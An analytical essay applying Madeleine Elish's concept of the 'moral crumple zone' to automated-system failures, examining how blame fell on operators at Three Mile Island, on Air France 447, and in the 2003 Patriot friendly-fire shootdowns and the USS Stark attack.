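# Operators as Moral Crumple Zones: Who Is Blamed When Automated Weapons Fail

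## The moral crumple zone: the idea and the terms it needs

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) explains the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* by analogy with cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash that would otherwise reach the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed, bought and managed it.

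The idea clearly applies to air defence. Since the 1980s armed forces have relied on systems in which radars and computers find aircraft, label them and propose targets, while a small crew approves or stops the shot, sometimes with only seconds to decide. Such crews have shot down airliners and aircraft of their own side, which soldiers call fratricide or friendly fire. Some of the inquiries that followed led to charges against junior officers, and others led to no charges.

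Elish's published article draws its evidence from civilian cases, namely a nuclear accident, an air crash and self-driving cars. An early version, which she presented at the We Robot conference in 2016, also covered automated warfare, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. The military cases are needed to test whether the idea carries over to weapons.

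### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe had accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor, and the plant shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure but stuck open, and cooling water drained out. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they had learned to fear overfilling the system and their instruments suggested that this was happening. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck, if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone.

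So the operators' action mattered a great deal, but they had poor information. The light for the relief valve showed only that the signal to close had gone out, but the valve was still open. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the trivial ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

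Elish adds that some backup valves, which workers had wrongly left closed two days before, had no indicator in the control room. That seems to be wrong, since operators testified to the Kemeny Commission that a maintenance tag had covered one of the indicator lights. Their testimony moves part of the fault from the room's design to the way managers ran it, as does a shift supervisor's testimony that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

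There had also been warnings. In September 1977 operators at Davis-Besse, a plant with the same make of reactor, had made the same mistake with the same kind of stuck valve, without serious harm. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memorandum urging clear instructions for operators, but none went out.

Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story a month later also led with human error and mentioned the control room's design only at the end. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but it held that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes and called an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable". Elish considers the commission partly complicit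 in blaming the operators, since it also wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major one. Her reading has some support, because the commissioners did call inappropriate operator action the major factor in making the accident serious. However, they traced that action to deficient training, unclear procedures, unlearned lessons from earlier incidents and the design of the control room, and they attributed these shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator. Elish bases her case for a crumple zone here on press coverage and a later television documentary, and she reports no punishment of any operator. Public blame of this kind is weaker than a criminal charge but can outlast an expert report.

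### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 is fly-by-wire, which means the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that moves the control surfaces. Normally the computer blocks any input that would stall the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at so steep an angle that they lose lift.

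The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minutes in its final report of July 2012. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the computer switched to a control mode without stall protection. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. The crew never understood that they were stalling, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

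The pilots had enough height to recover by pushing the nose down, but the cockpit made this hard to see. The pilots got no message that the speed readings disagreed and had no display of the angle of attack, the quantity that defines a stall. The software also discarded the angle readings whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the stall warning depended on them, so the alarm went quiet when the stall was deepest. When the pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the alarm came back, so the correct move set off the warning. Elish points out that the side-sticks gave neither pilot any feel of what the other was doing.

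Several earlier decisions contributed to the crash. Air France had given the copilots no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace this model of probe because of earlier losses of airspeed readings, but the first aircraft received its new probes only two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied the icing incidents and chosen not to make the replacement compulsory.

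News coverage left out most of this or mentioned it late. CNN's story, which Elish quotes, focused on pilots who did not know how to react and did not mention the probe replacement until its second half. In the trade press, AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) treated obeying the flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, as a personal failing. The investigators had made such stories easy to write. Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of the accident are things the crew did or failed to do, and training and cockpit design come later, among the explanations.

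Elish also argues that the structure of regulation and certification steers blame toward the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this rule while autopilots took over most of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the human a specified time to take over. An autopilot that disconnects in a storm can therefore count as having worked correctly, and since no certificate covers the handover itself, the failure is attributed to the pilot. The guidance she cites is American and covers small aeroplanes, whereas the A330 is a European airliner, so her argument is better read as an account of how certification tends to work than as a finding about this aircraft.

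### The 2026 ruling

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026). The appeal judges found that the companies' accumulated faults had started the chain of events that included the pilots' actions. Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and told airlines too little about them, and Air France had failed to train and inform its crews. The court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that "nothing can be held against them".

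Each company was fined the legal maximum of €225,000, which CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) equated to a few minutes' revenue. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that both companies had announced appeals, so the verdict is not final. The phrase "solely and entirely" leaves the crew no share of the blame, which fits poorly with the BEA's finding that inappropriate control inputs took the aircraft out of safe flight in under a minute. A court can assign an operator too little blame as well as too much. By the time of the verdict, however, the account blaming the pilots had been circulating for almost 14 years.

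### When blame reaches the operator

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error caused them, and the screen indicated to the technician that no dose had been delivered. A *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The fault emerged slowly, so months of inquiry preceded the publicity, and the technicians could learn that something was wrong only from patients' reports of pain. The crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by contrast, had partial information and visibly acted on it. Three cases cannot settle the point, but they suggest that operators become moral crumple zones only when their role is large enough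 to make them look like the cause.

The safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car had such a role. In March 2018 the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's set-up disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while that software was driving. Within days the police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver had been looking down before the impact, and police suspected she was streaming a television show, so she probably deserved some of the blame. Her job was an example of supervisory control, in which a person monitors and corrects an automatic system instead of operating it by hand. People do this badly; Elish cites research showing that as automation increases, pilots' awareness generally drops and their manual skills decay. A related hazard is automation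 bias, the unwarranted reliance on what an automated system shows or recommends.

### Misplaced blame, missing blame and scapegoats

Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for the claim that no human can fairly be held responsible for some harms caused by machines, because the operator could not control the outcome and the designers could not foresee it. A moral crumple zone, by contrast, implies that someone else deserves the blame, or a larger part of it, but it falls on the operator. A responsibility gap can still lead to a moral crumple zone. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 account of how computing blurs accountability, for instance through the "problem of many hands", and argues that operators absorb the responsibility that no one else claims.

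A scapegoat is someone blamed or punished beyond their share of fault, which benefits others who were also at fault. Scapegoating does not require a machine, and usually somebody chooses the victim. Elish holds that a moral crumple zone is more than scapegoating. Legal rules, certification and press habits can push blame towards the operator without anyone intending it, and the system then appears faultless.

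Suppose an air defence crew shoots down a friendly jet because the software labelled it a missile. If the manufacturer knew of the fault and hid it from crews, and the inquiry blames only the crew, the crew is a moral crumple zone. If the crew's colonel received a warning about the fault, withheld it and now steers the inquiry towards the crew to save his career, they are scapegoats as well. If nobody could have foreseen the fault and the crew could not have detected it, there may be a responsibility gap, and punishing any individual would be unfair.

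### How an air defence engagement runs

Most of the military cases involve air defence, and the automated engagements in them follow much the same order.

1. **Detection.** A radar picks up an object, and a computer joins successive returns into a track, a moving point with a height, speed and heading.
2. **Track classification.** The software compares the track's behaviour with stored profiles and labels it an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other kind of object. The label also sets the pace, since an incoming missile leaves the crew far less time than an aircraft does.
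3. **IFF**, or identification friend or foe. The system sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend. Silence proves little, because the transponder may be off, broken or on the wrong code, and an airliner does not carry the military codes at all.
4. **Display.** The crew gets a symbol on a screen with a few figures beside it, often with a recommendation to fire. They rarely see the aircraft itself.
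5. **Approval or veto.** A human accepts the engagement, stops it or lets it run.
6. **Launch.** On some systems the crew can still order the missile to destroy itself, if they notice the error in the seconds before impact.

The phrases about humans and loops describe human control over the fifth step. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, no one has a role between detection and launch, and people make their decisions earlier, when they switch the system on and set its rules. One weapon can work in more than one of these ways. Patriot, the American system whose crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode.

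In all of these arrangements, the human acts late in the process. An operator in the loop judges the output of software that has already found the object, labelled it and queried it. Approval gives the operator real control only if they have independent information to check the label against and time to use it, but it always leaves a record of who pressed the button.

### Four questions for each case

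The cases differ in country, weapon and decade, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did the operator control? The law or a manual may give an operator full authority over a launch that the software has in practice already shaped.
2. What could the operator know at the time, from the display, from training and from warnings that had actually reached the crew?
3. Which earlier decisions, by designers, buyers, commanders or regulators, made the error likely?
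4. Where did blame and punishment land?

The first two questions correspond to what philosophers call the control condition and the knowledge condition. Under these conditions, it is fair to blame a person only if they could have acted otherwise and knew, or should have known, the risk. The last question covers headlines, findings of fault, lost careers and prison sentences, which do not always fall on the same person. Operators may also blame themselves, whatever an inquiry finds, and the lasting distress that can follow is a form of moral injury.

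A case fits Elish's concept only if the operator's share of the blame exceeds their share of control. Nobody can measure control precisely, so the test calls for judgement, and people judging the same event can reach different answers. Flight 447 fits the concept in the news coverage of 2012 but not in the Paris ruling of 2026. An operator who had a clear warning, had time to act on it and fired anyway is at fault, however much automation surrounded the decision.

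## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18

In the opening weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases the crews believed they were firing at an incoming missile, because their screens showed one.

The Army fielded Patriot in 1984, chiefly to shoot down aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode a human controls each engagement ("in the loop"), while in its automatic mode a human only supervises ("on the loop"). A contractor's engineer told John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying ballistic missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered air. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that early studies he worked on found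 the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that leave too little time for step-by-step human control.

By 2003 Patriot was mainly a defense against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Two soldiers ran each battery's engagements from a truck-mounted cabin. At the battalion command post, an officer called the tactical director oversaw several batteries.

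### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the RAF board of inquiry that reconstructed the flight.

Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF before engine start and found it working, but the test covered only Mode 4, the encrypted form of the signal. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission, and thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason. Some such failures did not show in the cockpit. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times, and they were set correctly.

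As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria that Patriot's computer used for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The lack of an IFF reply also counted towards the classification, and the battery's interrogator received none from the Tornado. The symbol on the battery crew's screen then indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They launched a Patriot in self-defence, and it hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard instantly.

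The battery should also have been able to identify the Tornado by Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but it had not loaded the codes. A power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying on Mode 1 too, but the board judged that the missing codes had made the accident more likely. The codes were probably missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no data link. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

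Nobody above the crew approved the launch. The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence, and the board found that the crew had complied with them. The Ministry of Defence did not say in its summary whether Patriot was in automatic mode, but it treated the launch as the crew's decision.

Sources disagree on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The board put it at about one minute. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gave a minute and placed the aircraft about 16 miles away, but that implies a speed of some 960 miles an hour, which is implausible for a bomber coming home to land. John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the time at less than ten seconds. The difference matters for judging the crew because the board concluded that, if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified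 the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was a real option if they had a minute, though a frightening one for people who thought a missile was about to hit them, but it was hardly an option if they had only ten seconds.

According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, so every Patriot warning of one was false. The crew could not have known this at the time.

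### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any shot. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so switching a launcher from standby to ready now meant, in effect, firing it.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala, south of Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which designated the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also identified a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the other units more confident. The command post then ordered the launch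 of two missiles.

Hawley describes that last step differently. In his account, the tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The system launched by itself as soon as a launcher was ready. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported Central Command's finding that the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. That finding is compatible with Hawley's version but does not settle whether it is correct. If Hawley is right, the human in the loop triggered the launch without deciding to fire.

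The two accounts also differ on what was on the screen. Central Command held that the batteries had misidentified White's aircraft. Hawley holds that there was no object behind the track, and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. The Patriot model used that night, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The missile found no ballistic missile and locked onto the nearby F/A-18. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested a similar explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), in which neighbouring batteries picked up each other's radar signals and generated false targets, which the computers then matched with real aircraft. Under either interference explanation, the agreement between the batteries and the command post was weak evidence, because a shared source of interference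 could have misled all of them. If the track was a phantom, it also had no transponder to answer an IFF query.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) added details from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown. The operators could have called up the track's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a ballistic missile, but the battery fired before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen began showing White's leader, in a second F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to check the flight data. They had more time because they were well to the rear. Riggs's sources told him that the next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missile tracks at once and held fire because its commanders no longer trusted the system. Nobody can reconstruct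 the full sequence of events because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, which Riggs quoted, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the information did not reach units in Kuwait. Riggs himself saw false tracks in Kuwait in the weeks before the war. On one occasion an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted "Don't shoot!", and the soldiers later said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews had to learn by experience to tell them from real ones.

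According to UPI (2003), White, the F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last email home that more than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq every day and that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

In the third incident, which happened between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar. He believed the radar had targeted his aircraft and took it for an enemy air defence system. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News. The reports do not mention any penalty for the pilot.

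CBS News described White's death as the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friendly targets from enemy ones, apparently counting this incident. In this case, though, the pilot misidentified the Patriot and attacked it. The incident shows that the problem went beyond Patriot's software, because coalition forces generally had poor means of recognising each other.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

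The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board to assess Patriot's performance in the war. Its task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. The task force warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly why the friendly fire happened, but it identified three shortfalls.

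The Mode 4 IFF system performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed this weakness, and the task force remained "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

The second shortfall was a lack of shared information. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar aircraft mostly could not exchange data and match their tracks, although military planners tended to assume they did. A battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", connected only to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes only weakly. The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case of this isolation.

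Finally, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

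When MIT Technology Review asked Raytheon about the misidentifications, a company spokesman emailed the report's statement that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. The statement is accurate, but the email left out the third shortfall, which concerned Patriot's own software, displays and operating protocol.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The task force described a mismatch without explaining how it had come about. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the official inquiry reports, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

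Their causal model begins with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, paying little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Over 25 years the crew's job gradually shifted from operating the weapon to supervising it, but training, procedures and staffing changed little.

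Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and crew training and battle procedures did not cover it. Testers dismissed human performance problems as training issues to address later, and most were never fixed. The Army's programme relied on operators to compensate for the classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. In Elish's analogy, the crews were in the crumple zone before the war began, because the design depended on them to absorb errors that nobody had told them to expect.

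Unit culture and training also encouraged crews to rely on the machine. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its units adopted a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called rote drills, which rewarded crews for completing a routine and gave them little practice in judging doubtful tracks. The branch also tended to place inexperienced people in key positions in the battery cabin and the battalion command post. The British board similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught it to spot false alarms.

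The result was automation bias. Hawley nevertheless cautioned against blaming the operators too much, since in his view they had largely done what the Army had taught them. He traced their failings to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Hawley had a stake in the outcome. In 1992 he had written an unpublished paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode, and an investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. His model also rests on two incidents and partly on classified reports that outsiders cannot check. Still, the Defense Science Board and the British board, which did not share his stake, reached much the same findings on trust and training.

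Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a label that would probably have changed after a short delay. In the F/A-18 case, the bias explains why three groups of soldiers believed there was a missile, but the launch itself came from confusion about which mode the batteries were in. The officers who held fire on the second F/A-18 had the same system and presumably much the same training, which suggests that extra time could overcome the bias. Operators can also rely on automation too little, as investigators concluded about the crews of USS Stark and USS Vincennes in the 1980s.

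### Eleven engagements, 41,000 sorties

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's report calls this fratricide rate of 18 per cent unacceptable. It makes the system sound very inaccurate.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot shot down two of them, or one in every 20,500. That rate is low, but friendly flights outnumbered real missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small error rate can produce as many shots at friendly aircraft as there are enemy missiles.

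The relation is simple to write down. If *N* is the number of friendly sorties, *e* the chance that a sortie ends in a Patriot shootdown, and *H* the number of real missiles engaged, then the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down is *N* × *e*, and their share of all engagements is

*N* × *e* / (*N* × *e* + *H*).

An error rate of one in 20,500 over 41,000 sorties gives two errors. With nine missiles, errors make up 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 per cent, of the total. The table changes one number at a time.

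| Chance of a shootdown per friendly sortie | Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 205,000 (ten times lower) | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,050 (ten times higher) | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500, under heavy missile attack | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

At ten times the error rate, Patriot would still have engaged only one in every 2,050 friendly flights, yet more than two thirds of its engagements would have been against its own side. The last row, with 900 incoming missiles, is closer to the war for which engineers had designed the automatic mode, and there the same errors would be a very small share of engagements. In the conditions of 2003, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties to keep friendly aircraft below one per cent of its engagements.

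Sorties are a crude unit, however. A single flight might pass several batteries, and each would track and classify it repeatedly. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, the Defense Science Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, which would make the error rate per observation far lower than one in 20,500. But many sorties never came near a Patriot, and counting them makes the system look safer than it was for those that did. A Tornado with a dead transponder, descending towards a radar, was also in much more danger than the average flight.

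The calculation also measures the software, the crew and the rules of engagement together, so it cannot show how often the software was wrong. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, almost none of which led to a launch. If that is roughly right, the classifier made many more than two mistakes and people caught nearly all of them, which would count strongly in the crews' favour. With only two events, the underlying average could be anything from about 0.2 to seven such shootdowns in a war of this size.

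The arithmetic does show that crews in Iraq should have given an alert little weight, because a missile symbol was much more likely to be a mistake there than under a massed attack. Crews could have allowed for this only if someone had told them that the software misclassified aircraft and how rare real missiles were likely to be, but they were trained to trust the software.

### Where the blame went

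The dead airmen were blamed first. Riggs reported that the Patriot battery he had been with heard that the Tornado's crew were at fault, and press reports later claimed that they had not switched on their IFF. The British board rejected this, concluding that the navigator had not disabled the system, accidentally or deliberately, and that neither man knew it had failed. For a time, the Tornado's crew fitted Elish's concept better than the soldiers who shot them down, because people blamed them for a device that had broken without warning.

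The board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, autonomous battery operation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the fault in the Tornado's IFF, air routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The board did not assign fault to any individual. After reviewing its work, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning that would work in every kind of failure. In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), Scott McCarthy argues that most conventional accident analyses stop once they have found an operator to blame. The British board had an obvious operator to blame but also examined equipment,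 procedures and planning.

US Central Command also cleared the crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules when they fired. Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. It traced the shootdown to a failure in the British aircraft, whereas the British board had criticised the American rules that the crew were following.

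General Vane criticized the operators most harshly, citing a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of their displays and an "absolute trust in automation". The project he commissioned became known as Patriot Vigilance. But he was asking how the problem had arisen, and his description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" is closer to an account of an impossible task than to an accusation.

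The F/A-18 case came closer to punishment. An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general. The board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, which Patriot allows, but did not do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was a clear example of hindsight bias. The timing supports his view. According to White's father, the pilot saw the missiles launch and they hit him less than ten seconds later. In that time, the director would have had to realise that an order to get ready had fired the weapon, doubt a track that two batteries and the command post had all accepted, and send the command to abort.

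Hawley does not record whether the Army issued the reprimand. Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", which suggests that it did not. But an Army reprimand can be an administrative measure, so Central Command may not have counted it as discipline. White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, had feared that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical faults. When the findings came out, he told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

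The military's remedies mostly targeted the system. After White's death the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, and they did not launch again during the war. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Units therefore no longer need to rely on the standby arrangement that had failed over Karbala. Instructors also began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. The Army made less progress on building operators' experience, since its personnel system kept moving them on before they had mastered the job. A 2006 test of new Patriot software still produced fratricides like those of 2003.

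The 2003 shootdowns therefore fit the moral crumple zone only in part. As the concept requires, operators had limited control and poor information, and earlier decisions had made their errors likely. But the blame they received was mild and mostly verbal, and three separate reviews drew attention to design, training and command. The crews were cleared, but no developer or senior commander appears to have faced a penalty for leaving the misclassification problem out of training, even though it was known. An inquiry is known to have proposed a penalty only for the tactical director, who had made a mistake about an improvised arrangement that had been in use for ten days at most.

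## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: faults found for too little reliance on automation

The Patriot crews of 2003 drew criticism for trusting their screens, but in the 1980s investigators had faulted two US Navy crews in the Persian Gulf for relying too little on automation. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun might have stopped the missiles, but it did not fire. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

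Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The US Navy patrolled there to protect shipping, and it saw Iran as the more likely enemy.

### USS Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation into the Stark incident, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has made its findings public. On the evening of 17 May 1987 the ship was in international waters, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. An American radar aircraft was tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, knew about the fighter and at 20:15 told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief to watch it closely. Moncrief was the officer on watch in charge of the combat information centre, the room from which the crew would fight the ship.

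The Stark's own radar picked up the Mirage at 20:58, at about the time Brindel went to his cabin, and nobody told him. At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard warning. Moncrief said, "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. The pilot fired his first Exocet missile at 21:07. The Stark sent its first radio challenge at 21:08, at about the time he fired the second. The first missile hit at 21:09.

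The ship carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles in the last seconds of their flight. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself. Sharp found that Phalanx had stayed in stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling Moncrief. The weapons control console also had no operator, and the ship's second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, was sitting there. The crew fired no weapons and never turned the ship to bring them to bear.

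Brindel, however, said he had kept Phalanx in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. In both accounts, the gun could not have fired without a human, and nobody gave the order to fire.

It is less clear whether Phalanx would have saved the ship. Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the Stark without the ship having to take the first hit, as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* was more doubtful, because the missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone. Three days before the attack, the Navy had also tested a ship of the same class against simulated Exocets, and the ship's sensors had at times lost the incoming missile.

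The same analysis describes how false alarms can lead to a missed attack. The Stark had a receiver that listened for the radar signals of incoming missiles and sounded an alarm. The main operator had switched the sound off because, he later explained, it went off too easily and distracted him from his other work. Neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The software may have been partly at fault, since the Navy admitted that the receiver's library of missile signals might have been out of date.

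Moncrief also had reason to be calm, because Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American. Briefings had warned of an indiscriminate attack, but commanders also feared the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft. The rules of engagement still allowed the ship to defend itself, as the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had prepared to do on 14 May. When a Mirage came within 39 miles, they radioed the pilot, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship.

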